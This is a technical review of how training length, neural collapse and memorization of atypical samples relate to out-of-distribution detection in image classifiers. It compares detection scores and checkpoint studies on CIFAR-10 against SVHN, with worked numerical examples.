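# Training length, memorization and neural collapse as predictors of out-of-distribution detection

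## How novel inputs are detected and how neural collapse is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. Image classifiers need this check because they assign even unfamiliar inputs to one of their training classes, often with high confidence. A detector computes a score from the network's response to each input and rejects the input when the score falls below a threshold. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). OOD inputs here are those that belong to none of the training classes.

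Many detectors work on an already trained classifier, without retraining it or using examples of novel inputs. Their success therefore depends on how the network was trained, including for how long. Late in training, a network's internal representations of each class tend to form a tight cluster. Researchers call this neural collapse, and they disagree about whether it helps detection.

A common test uses two public image collections. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. SVHN holds house numbers cropped from street photographs. The experimenter trains the network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and no SVHN images, then mixes the other 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with SVHN images and checks how well the score tells the two apart.

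SVHN images are fairly easy to distinguish from CIFAR-10 images, since digits look little like frogs or trucks. Researchers call such inputs far OOD, and inputs that resemble the training classes near OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, averages results separately for the two groups. When CIFAR-10 is the training set, it counts SVHN as far OOD and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, as near OOD. The grouping depends partly on the method used. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, sorted datasets by distances computed with CLIP, a model of images and text, and SVHN fell in a middle group.

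### Four scores

A classifier handles an input x in two stages. Its many layers first turn x into a list of numbers h, the features. A final linear layer then computes one number per class, the logit z_c = w_c·h + b_c, where w_c is the weight vector of class c and b_c a constant. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)),

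where C is the number of classes.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = the largest of p_1, …, p_C.

This score uses only the network's final output, the probability of the predicted class. A high probability doesn't reliably mean that an input is familiar, since one classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score can still help detect novel inputs if they tend to score lower than familiar ones. In this case, a real digit scored higher than a noise image about nine times in ten.

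Softmax discards some information on the way. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) both give a top probability of 0.9995. Yet the overall size of the logits is itself a clue, because training pushes up the logit of the correct class on ID inputs. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps it:

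S(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)).

The energy score is about 10 for the first set of logits above and about 5 for the second. It behaves like a smoothed version of the largest logit. Energy itself is the negative of this score, as in physics, where likely states have low energy. The sign used here makes ID inputs score high. The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be high for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image. The same network gives them top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which barely distinguish them, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

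The other two scores bypass the logits and work on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, observed that an input can lie far from the boundary between two classes, and so earn a confident prediction, while also lying far from all the training data. Their remedy starts from the mean feature vector μ_c of each class, computed over the training set, and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features scatter around their own class mean, pooled over all classes. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

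S(x) = −(smallest value over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)).

With a single feature, the distance reduces to (h − μ_c)²/σ², the squared gap measured in units of the usual spread σ. With many features, a deviation counts less in directions where the training features vary more. The full method of Lee and colleagues also perturbs each input slightly and combines distances from several layers, but the basic score needs only the last features.

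Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, replaces distance with density. After training, one pass over the training set yields a mean μ_c and a separate covariance Σ_c for every class. These define one Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, per class. The score is the log-density of an input's features under the weighted sum of the Gaussians:

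S(x) = log(π_1 N(h; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_C N(h; μ_C, Σ_C)),

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, this one allows some classes to be more spread out than others, and the height of each bell matters too: a tight class has a tall, narrow peak. Mukhoti and colleagues take h from the last convolutional layer.

Both feature-based scores fail if the network gives an OOD input, such as a house number, the same features as trucks. Mukhoti and colleagues call this feature collapse. It is distinct from neural collapse, which describes how the features of training inputs cluster. To prevent feature collapse, DDU uses networks with residual connections, which are shortcuts around layers, and applies spectral normalization, which limits how far a layer can stretch the differences between its inputs. Together, these encourage distances between features to reflect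 distances between inputs. Later scores such as NECO and NCI derive directly from the geometry of neural collapse.

### AUROC and FPR95

An engineer can set a detector's threshold using ID data alone. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes the usual choice, which is the value that accepts 95% of a held-out set of ID inputs. This determines how many familiar inputs the detector wrongly rejects, but not how many novel inputs it wrongly accepts. Both standard measures of the latter require OOD examples.

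AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly has an AUROC of 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose detector A gives five ID inputs the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and four OOD inputs the scores 5, 4, 2 and 1. This makes 20 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The ID score is higher in all 16 pairs that include one of the four highest ID scores, and in two of the four pairs that include the 3, so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.90. Accepting at least 95% of the five ID inputs means accepting all five, so the threshold is 3. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs with scores 5 and 4, so FPR95 is 2/4,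 or 50%.

Detector B gives the ID inputs 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the OOD inputs 8.5, 4, 2 and 1. One OOD input now outscores four of the five ID inputs, so ID inputs win only 16 of the 20 pairs and the AUROC drops to 0.80. But only that OOD input passes the threshold of 5, so FPR95 improves to 25%. AUROC takes every pair into account, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores, so a single odd-looking ID input, such as an unusual truck, can make it much worse.

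The same reversal occurs with real data. Liu and colleagues found that, for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the energy score has a better FPR95 than the softmax score but a worse AUROC. A change in training could also appear to help on one measure and hurt on the other.

| Study | Network | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-34 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
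| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-34 | Mahalanobis, last features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | WideResNet | Maximum softmax probability | 0.919 | 48.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | WideResNet | Energy | 0.910 | 35.6% |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Softmax entropy | 0.944 | – |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Energy | 0.946 | – |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | DDU log-density | 0.979 | – |

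In all rows, CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset and SVHN is the out-of-distribution dataset. Softmax entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes and is closely related to the maximum softmax probability.

Scores can be compared fairly only between rows from the same study, and even their ranking within a study may not hold for other networks. Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score clearly beat softmax. Kim and Yoon (2026) found that it did worse when they averaged over six OOD datasets with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.899 and an FPR95 of 66.5% against 51.3%. Results vary even more for ODIN, a softmax-based score that perturbs each input to raise its top probability. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.97 for ODIN, while *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution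 Detection* (2026) reports 0.85. Some of that gap may come from tuning, since ODIN has settings that its inventors adjusted on OOD examples. But the same formula is in effect a different detector on each network, and networks can differ in how far their training has gone.

### The terminal phase of training

Networks are trained to reduce a loss over many epochs, each a full pass through the training data. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly. A prediction that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 is already right, but raising that probability to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.01. Practitioners therefore routinely train well past the point where the training error reaches zero.

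Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this stretch the terminal phase of training. They mark its start at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because a few wrong labels can keep a network from reaching 100%. They trained 480 networks from three architecture families on seven image datasets, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the rest, and measured the last-layer features throughout training. The features grew steadily more regular, and much of the change came after the training errors had disappeared.

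Papyan and colleagues describe the state that training approaches by four properties, which the literature abbreviates as NC1 to NC4:

- Within each class, the features of all training examples shrink onto the class mean (NC1).
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread as far apart in angle as they can (NC2).
- The weight vector of each class lines up with that class's mean, a property called self-duality (NC3).
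- The network's decision comes to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean (NC4).

The arrangement in the second property is called a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). Two class means point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1). For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the cosine is −1/9, which is an angle of about 96 degrees.

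Papyan and colleagues prove that if the first two of the four properties hold exactly, a linear classifier that is optimal in either of two standard senses must also satisfy the last two. A real network only approaches this state, and the four properties can develop at different rates during training.

### Metrics of collapse

Each property has at least one metric, and all of them fall toward zero as collapse strengthens. The one that matters most for detection is also called NC1. It compares two covariance matrices. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training examples, each compared with its own class mean. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes, where μ_G is the overall mean. Then

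NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C.

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, used because Σ_B usually has no ordinary inverse here. Ten class means vary in at most nine directions, while a network may have hundreds of features. NC1 therefore measures the scatter within classes (noise) relative to the distance between them (signal). Shrinking all the features equally does not lower NC1, because both kinds of spread shrink together.

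With two equally large classes and a single feature whose class means are +1 and −1, the overall mean is 0 and Σ_B is the average of 1² and (−1)², which is 1. If the standard deviation within each class is 0.5, Σ_W is 0.25 and NC1 is 0.25/(1 × 2) = 0.125. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, Σ_W is 0.01 and NC1 falls to 0.005, where a lower value means stronger collapse.

Papers differ in how they normalize this quantity. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which gives 0.25 and 0.01 for the same two cases. The factor by which the two formulas differ depends on the data. Suppose the first case had a second feature, unrelated to the first, with a mean of 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.5. The version of Papyan and colleagues would stay at 0.125, because the pseudoinverse ignores directions in which the class means do not differ. The ratio of traces would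 double from 0.25 to 0.5. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* takes the onset of collapse to be the first epoch in which NC1 falls below a chosen cut-off, so the formula of Papyan and colleagues could give a different onset for the same network.

The metric for equal norms is the standard deviation of the lengths of the centred class means, μ_c − μ_G, divided by their average length. It is 0 when the lengths are equal and 0.16 when they are 0.8, 1 and 1.2. The same calculation applies to the weight vectors w_c. To check for equal angles, Papyan and colleagues compute the cosine between every pair of centred means and report the standard deviation of these cosines. A second metric, the average of |cosine + 1/(C − 1)|, is zero only when the angles are equal and as large as possible. With two classes of equal size, the centred means are always opposite and equally long, so both conditions always hold.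 The toy example can therefore illustrate NC1 but not NC2.

The self-duality metric is the sum of squared differences between two matrices, one made of the weight vectors and the other of the centred class means, each scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. A value of 0 means that the matrices are proportional. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* instead uses one minus the average cosine between each weight vector and its class mean. When the weight vectors all have the same length and the class means all have the same length, the first metric is exactly twice the second. For the nearest-mean rule, the metric is the share of inputs on which the rule and the network disagree.

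All the metrics except the last normally describe training data, but a detector in use receives new ID inputs, whose spread may be much larger than NC1 suggests. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet-18 whose CIFAR-10 features collapse on the training set but not on the test set.

### Why the effect on detection is uncertain

The matrix Σ_W in NC1 is the same pooled covariance that the Mahalanobis score inverts, so collapse directly affects that score. In the earlier example with two classes at +1 and −1, an OOD input with feature value 0 would lie midway between them. If the within-class standard deviation is 0.5, that input's squared Mahalanobis distance is 4, while ID inputs have an average squared distance of 1 from their own class mean. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the OOD input's squared distance is 100 and the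 ID average is still 1, so the OOD input is easy to detect.

That gain depends on new ID inputs clustering as tightly as the training examples and on the OOD input's feature staying where it is. If the standard deviation of the new ID inputs stays at 0.5 while that of the training features falls to 0.1, the new inputs' average distance rises to 25, and the ratio stays at 4 to 1. If further training moves the OOD input's feature from 0 to +1, it sits on a class mean, and the input scores as a perfect member of that class however small NC1 has become.

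Papyan and colleagues present the terminal phase as beneficial, and in most cases it did slightly improve test accuracy. The accuracy of their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.7% when the training error first reached zero to 89.4% at the last epoch, although that of their ImageNet ResNet fell from 65.4% to 64.5%. They did not test OOD detection, and later studies disagree about whether training longer, and so collapsing further, makes novel inputs easier or harder to detect. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, found that a checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, from the middle of training detects OOD inputs better than the final one. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which applies the DDU score to CIFAR-10 and SVHN, reports that collapse and AUROC rise together over the full 350 epochs, but that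 the link disappears in the last 200.

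## Detection measured at successive checkpoints of one training run

Saving checkpoints throughout a run and applying the same score to each is the most direct way to see how training length affects detection. The checkpoints share the same architecture, training images and starting weights, but most schedules lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, as training proceeds. A change in detection late in a run may therefore come from the extra epochs or from the smaller updates.

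### A peak before the end of training

Zhu and colleagues trained DenseNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and tracked FPR95 under the energy score for three OOD datasets. FPR95 was best near epoch 60 and then worsened, while the loss on both training and test images continued to fall. The network was therefore not overfitting in the usual sense, which would have made it worse on the test images.

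Between epochs 60 and 100, the network grew more confident about both CIFAR-10 and OOD images, and their energy scores overlapped more. A uniform rise in scores would not have changed FPR95, because its threshold is reset at every checkpoint. If 5% of ID inputs score below 6 and training adds 2 to every score, the threshold moves from 6 to 8 and the same OOD inputs are accepted as ID. FPR95 worsens when OOD scores rise more than the lowest ID scores, for example when training adds 2 to the ID scores and 3 to the OOD scores. Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse detection to the memorization of atypical samples late in training.

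The peak also appeared under other learning-rate schedules. The main experiments use cosine annealing, which lowers the learning rate from 0.1 along a smooth curve. Zhu and colleagues also tried a schedule that stays constant for a third of the run and then falls linearly, one that subtracts 0.01 every ten epochs, and one that divides the rate by ten every 30 epochs. They tested all four on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as the OOD set. An intermediate checkpoint again did better than the last one on both AUROC and FPR95.

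A second architecture, the Wide-ResNet WRN-40-4, also detected out-of-distribution images best before the end of the run. This held for SVHN and Textures (images of surface patterns) when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, and for iNaturalist and two scene datasets, Places365 and SUN, when it was trained on CIFAR-100. Scores other than energy, including ODIN, also worked best at an earlier checkpoint.

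Zhu and colleagues plot the gaps between the best and last checkpoints instead of tabulating them. They do tabulate results for the finished networks over repeated runs. These are the figures for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with the spread across runs:

| Network | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | Energy | 0.928 ± 0.019 | 46.4% ± 7.3 |
| DenseNet-101 | Mahalanobis | 0.981 ± 0.009 | 7.1% ± 2.0 |
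| WRN-40-4 | Energy | 0.863 ± 0.039 | 72.8% ± 13.8 |
| WRN-40-4 | Mahalanobis | 0.975 ± 0.002 | 12.1% ± 0.7 |

Under the energy score, two runs of the same recipe can easily differ by ten percentage points of FPR95, so a gap between two checkpoints of a single run is weak evidence that further training changed detection unless other runs show the same gap.

### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

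Zhu and colleagues report that some earlier checkpoint always detects OOD inputs better than the final one. The comparison partly guarantees this, because the best checkpoint is chosen from a set that includes the final one. The best checkpoint therefore can never do worse than the final one, and any fluctuation along the curve is enough to put it ahead.

This effect grows with the noise in the measurements and the number of checkpoints the experimenter examines. Suppose ten checkpoints all have the same underlying FPR95 of 40%, and chance shifts each measurement independently with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Over many repetitions, the last checkpoint averages 40%, while the lowest of the ten averages about 35.4%, an apparent gain of 4.6 points. With 50 checkpoints, the apparent gain grows to about 6.7 points. Neighbouring checkpoints of a real run resemble each other, so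 they count as fewer independent tries, and the bias is smaller than in this example but does not disappear.

A small part of the fluctuation comes from the finite number of test images. With 10,000 OOD images and an FPR95 of 40%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. Training can add more, because each update changes the weights and may happen to make house numbers easier or harder to distinguish from trucks. When a checkpoint gains from such a change, the improvement on those house numbers is real. But it may vanish with another random seed or another kind of novel input, and the detector is meant to work on kinds of input that aren't known in advance.

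Averaging over runs reduces the bias from picking the best epoch only if the curves are averaged before the epoch is chosen, so that much of the fluctuation cancels first. Finding the best epoch in each run and then averaging the results keeps the bias, because every run contributes a checkpoint that scored well partly by chance. A cleaner procedure chooses the epoch using some seeds and OOD datasets, then reports its advantage over the last epoch on others.

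Selecting the best epoch cannot easily explain a steady decline. In the curves of Zhu and colleagues, detection worsens over a long stretch after epoch 60 on several OOD datasets and with two architectures, whereas chance alone would produce isolated dips. This is fairly good evidence that detection declines late in these runs. However, the gaps between the best and last epochs probably overstate how much a practitioner would gain by stopping earlier, and a practitioner without OOD examples could not find the best epoch this way.

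### Fifteen runs of 350 epochs

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, followed much longer runs. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 15 random seeds for 350 epochs, lowering the learning rate at epochs 150 and 250. Every ten epochs they computed the AUROC of the DDU score against SVHN and the metric for equal angles between class means, which falls as neural collapse strengthens.

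Across all seeds and epochs, the correlation between this metric and AUROC was −0.894. This is close to −1, the value for points lying exactly on a falling line, so detection generally improved as collapse increased. The roughly 500 points in the plot come from only 15 runs, and points within a run are far from independent.

A correlation over a whole run mostly reflects early learning. A network starts with random weights, so its class means have no particular arrangement and its features carry little information about an image's content. Within a few dozen epochs it has learned to classify, and both the geometry of its features and its out-of-distribution detection are far better. Haas and colleagues note that accuracy and AUROC approach noisy plateaus after only 50 epochs. The few checkpoints before that cover most of the range of both quantities and so largely determine the correlation.

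A strong correlation over a whole run can hide a late decline in detection. Suppose six successive checkpoints have angle metrics of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, and AUROCs of 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92. The correlation over all six is −0.96, which suggests that more collapse means better detection. But after the third checkpoint, AUROC falls as collapse increases, and the correlation over the last four checkpoints is +1. Anything else that changes steadily during training, such as the training loss, would also correlate strongly with AUROC over the whole run. The correlation of −0.894 therefore cannot show that collapse improves detection, or that it is worth training an already trained network further.

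The late part of the run is more relevant to that decision, and the two versions of the paper describe it differently. In the first draft, *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the link disappears after epoch 150, and detection can decline with collapse near the end. In the final version, Haas and colleagues write that too much collapse can slightly reduce AUROC, by less than 0.05 on average, and that overtraining carries very little risk.

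The two descriptions are compatible. According to the first draft, AUROC rose when the learning rate dropped at epoch 150. If AUROC then slowly declined, a straight line fitted to the late checkpoints could be nearly flat even though detection had passed its peak. The late checkpoints also tend to cluster by network, so a correlation across them mostly reflects differences between seeds. Subtracting each network's average before computing the correlation would isolate the effect of further training on a given network.

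The upper bound on the harm, 0.05, is larger than the 0.035 gap between softmax entropy and the DDU score in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN results of Mukhoti and colleagues. A loss close to that bound would cancel the benefit of choosing the better detector, whereas a loss of 0.005 would hardly matter.

Haas and colleagues also compared each network's degree of collapse with its highest AUROC. AUROC peaked within a similar range of collapse measurements across networks, but the measurements could not predict precisely where a given network would peak. This limits their use for deciding when to stop training, even where collapse and AUROC are strongly related on average.

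### How the two results might fit together

The two groups differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Haas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DenseNet-101, WRN-40-4 | ResNet-18 |
| Length of run | 100 epochs | 350 epochs |
| Learning rate | Smooth decay in the main runs | Drops at epochs 150 and 250 |
| Main score | Energy | DDU log-density |
| Main measure | FPR95 | AUROC |
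| OOD data | SVHN and several others | SVHN |
| Late in training | Clear worsening after about epoch 60 | No correlation (draft), AUROC loss under 0.05 (final) |

Some of these differences cannot explain the disagreement on their own. Both groups tested CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Zhu and colleagues saw an intermediate peak in both AUROC and FPR95, under a schedule with abrupt drops as well as smooth ones.

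The choice of measure may still make the disagreement look larger than it is. Under the energy score, the DenseNet and the Wide-ResNet in the table of finished networks above differ by 0.065 in AUROC but by 26 percentage points in FPR95. So a decline of a few hundredths in AUROC, which Haas and colleagues call slight, could look severe on a graph of FPR95.

The score is a more likely cause. Energy uses the logits, while DDU uses Gaussians refitted to the features at each checkpoint. If training scales up all the features by the same factor, the refitted Gaussians scale with them and DDU's ranking of inputs doesn't change. The Mahalanobis score, which also refits its means and covariance, suggests how DDU might have performed on the networks of Zhu and colleagues. On their finished DenseNet, it accepts 7.1% of SVHN images, against 46.4% for energy, so an earlier checkpoint could lower the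 Mahalanobis figure by at most 7.1 percentage points. Whatever happened after epoch 60, the finished network's features still separated SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images, but the energy score didn't capture that separation.

However, SVHN is unusually favourable for this type of score. On Places365, the same finished DenseNet has an AUROC of 0.640 with the Mahalanobis score and 0.930 with energy. The mild late decline that Haas and colleagues found for a feature-based score on SVHN may not hold for scene photographs.

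The two studies also differ in how detection changed as the learning rate fell. In the runs of Haas and colleagues, AUROC rose when the rate dropped at epoch 150. In the main runs of Zhu and colleagues, detection worsened as cosine annealing took the rate from about 0.035 at epoch 60 to nearly zero at epoch 100. Haas and colleagues also built on the DDU design, whose spectral normalization may have protected their networks from feature collapse late in training. Computing both the energy and DDU scores on the same checkpoints, for networks trained with and without spectral normalization, would separate the effect of the score from that of the normalization.

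### Where out-of-distribution features move during training

Two other groups tracked where OOD features lie relative to the structure that collapse creates. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, for 6,000 steps of 128 images, or about 15 passes through CIFAR-10. The transformer had already been trained on a large collection of other images.

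At regular intervals they compared the mean feature vector of each class, μ_c, with the mean of all OOD features, μ_OOD. Their metric is

the average over c of |μ_c·μ_OOD| / (‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖),

which is the average absolute cosine between the two. It is 0 when the OOD mean is at right angles to every class mean. With CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data, the metric fell toward low values in both networks, and further in the transformer. Ben Ammar and colleagues propose this tendency toward orthogonality as a fifth property of neural collapse, NC5.

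They also computed NC1 separately for ID and OOD inputs in networks trained on CIFAR-100. The ID value fell toward zero, while the OOD values grew or levelled off at a higher level, so the OOD classes did not form tight, well-separated clusters. Both trends suggest that longer training should help detectors that use features outside the directions of the class means.

Neither trend measures detection, and an average over OOD inputs can hide the few that closely resemble a class. Suppose 90% of OOD features point in a single direction orthogonal to every class mean, the other 10% coincide with the mean of the truck class, and all have length 1. The cosine between the truck mean and the OOD mean is then 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.9²), or about 0.11. If the other nine class means are orthogonal to the truck mean, their cosines are 0 and the metric averages to only 0.011, close to the ideal value of 0. Yet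 a detector based on the features would accept one OOD input in ten as a typical truck. Further training could improve the metric and worsen FPR95 if it moved most OOD features away from the classes but a few more onto them.

Training length is also harder to define for pretrained models. When Ben Ammar and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on ImageNet, the metric started at 0.2 or below for every OOD dataset and decreased only slightly. They suggest that pretraining had already brought the network close to the terminal phase. A few fine-tuning steps may therefore correspond to a late stage of an ordinary run, and the number of epochs is a poor indicator of collapse unless it includes pretraining.

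When within-class spread vanishes and the classifier weights align with the class means, each training feature, measured from the overall mean μ_G, points in the same direction as the weight vector of its class. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) tested whether new inputs show the same alignment by averaging the cosine between h − μ_G, where h is the input's feature vector, and the weight vector of the predicted class. From early in training, the average in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was higher for CIFAR-10 test images than for SVHN images.

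NCI, the detector that Liu and Qin built on this difference, already had an AUROC of 0.944 at epoch 50, against 0.913 for the maximum softmax probability. A detector based on collapse therefore doesn't need a fully collapsed network. The result doesn't show whether later checkpoints would do better or worse.

Liu and Qin also report results for a finished ResNet-18 from the OpenOOD benchmark, where NCI has an AUROC of 0.908 on SVHN and softmax has 0.915. The 0.944 and 0.908 figures come from different networks with different training recipes. Variation between networks could produce a gap of this size, so the lower figure is not clear evidence of a late decline like the one Zhu and colleagues found.

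### More accurate networks and better detectors

The late decline seems to contradict a well-known finding by Vaze and colleagues (2022) that networks with higher accuracy on their own classes also tend to be better at open-set recognition, the task of detecting inputs from classes absent from training. If accuracy and detection improve together, a checkpoint with higher accuracy should not be worse at detection.

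Zhu and colleagues respond that the earlier finding compares different models, while theirs compares stages of one model. The two findings can both hold, because architectures differ in ways that may affect both accuracy and detection, whereas checkpoints of one model share an architecture. Accuracy and detection could therefore improve together across models without doing so during a single training run.

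Zhu and colleagues offer weak evidence for the between-model half of this argument. They compare a DenseNet with 94.01% accuracy to a Wide-ResNet with 93.86%. The DenseNet has the higher AUROC under the energy score, 0.921 against 0.877 averaged over all their OOD datasets. But two networks cannot establish a correlation, and the accuracy gap of 0.15 points is smaller than the spread of 0.19 points across runs of the Wide-ResNet.

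In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the relationship between accuracy and detection on a much larger scale, with the architecture held fixed. They evaluated 21 detectors on each of 56 finished ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, using eight OOD datasets. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard network, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation, which compares only the ordering of the values, was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Over all the networks it was 0.04, which reflects neither the rise nor the decline.

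The rising part consists mostly of networks trained adversarially, on images altered to fool them, which lowers accuracy on normal images. It is therefore weak evidence about the early epochs of an ordinary run. Above the standard level, the outcome depended strongly on the detector. ReAct and SCALE, which adjust the features before computing an energy score, declined markedly, while KL matching, which compares an input's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, did not decline.

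Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline partly to methods such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. These methods raise accuracy but compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD scores overlap more. Detection can therefore get worse as accuracy improves, even if training length stays the same. Longer schedules also raise accuracy, but recipes often combine them with new augmentation and regularization, so the number of epochs alone may not explain the decline.

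## Tests of whether memorizing atypical samples harms detection

Zhu and colleagues propose that detection declines late in training because a network first learns what most training images in a class have in common and later memorizes the unusual ones, which makes it overconfident about OOD inputs. They tested this by training a network further on only unusual or only ordinary images, and by making finished networks forget part of what they had learned.

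### The atypical-sample hypothesis

An atypical sample is a training example unlike most of its class, such as a truck seen from directly above. According to *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet all contain many such samples, and a network can fit them only by memorizing their labels. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) gives a formal measure of how strongly training memorizes an example i:

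mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained on all examples) − P(correct on i, trained on all examples except i).

Each probability is the share of repeated training runs in which the network classifies the sample correctly. If networks classify the truck correctly in 95% of runs that include it in the training data and 10% of runs that leave it out, its score is 0.85. For an ordinary truck, the shares might be 99% and 98%, giving a score of 0.01, because networks can learn to recognize it from the other trucks.

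Memorization in this sense helps classification. A network that has not memorized the truck seen from above may also misclassify similar trucks in the test set. This is why test accuracy can keep rising while the network memorizes.

Zhu and colleagues reason as follows about their 100-epoch DenseNet run on CIFAR-10:

1. By about epoch 60, the network has learned the typical images. Those it still misclassifies lie close to the boundaries between classes, and many of them look odd.
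2. From then on, training lowers the loss by fitting these remaining images.
3. Fitting them makes the features of the training images more varied, so they overlap more with the features of OOD images.
4. The network therefore becomes more confident about OOD images.

This could happen, for example, if the network widens the region of feature space it assigns to trucks to include the truck seen from above. A photograph of a building may then fall into the added region.

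The evidence for the third step is a pair of t-SNE maps, which reduce the features to two dimensions. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, avoid such maps because they are highly sensitive to their settings. Zhu and colleagues identify atypical images by their loss at epoch 60 rather than by memorization scores, which would take many training runs to compute. However, a wrong label or a blurred picture can also cause a high loss.

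### Whether networks learn common examples first

The claim about learning order has some support from a different task, unsupervised outlier detection, where the training data contains outliers that are not labeled as such. Networks trained on such data tend to reduce their error on the common examples, or inliers, before they reduce it on the outliers. Researchers call this the inlier-memorization effect, although at that stage the network is learning a shared pattern, not memorizing individual examples.

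Kim and Kim (2026), in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, prove that the effect occurs in a simple autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. They write each training example as

x_i = μ + ξ_i + o_i,

where μ is the centre of the example's cluster, ξ_i is ordinary variation of length at most ε, and o_i is an extra deviation that is zero for inliers. An outlier is well separated if its o_i is longer than δ + 2ε, where δ is the distance between the two closest cluster centres. If outliers make up a limited share of every cluster, and some technical conditions hold, there is a stretch of training during which every inlier has a lower error than every well-separated outlier.

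This is because members of a cluster pull the weights in the same direction. Part of the proof uses a simplified network that receives the cluster centre in place of each input. In this network, the error that cluster members share shrinks geometrically, while the error specific to each example does not change.

Reconstruction error separates outliers from inliers for more epochs when clusters are tight and similar in size and when outliers are rare. Kim and Kim simulated 2,000 points in three clusters and counted the consecutive epochs in which this separation had an AUROC of at least 0.9. They found 391 such epochs when 3% of the points were outliers and 94 when 25% were.

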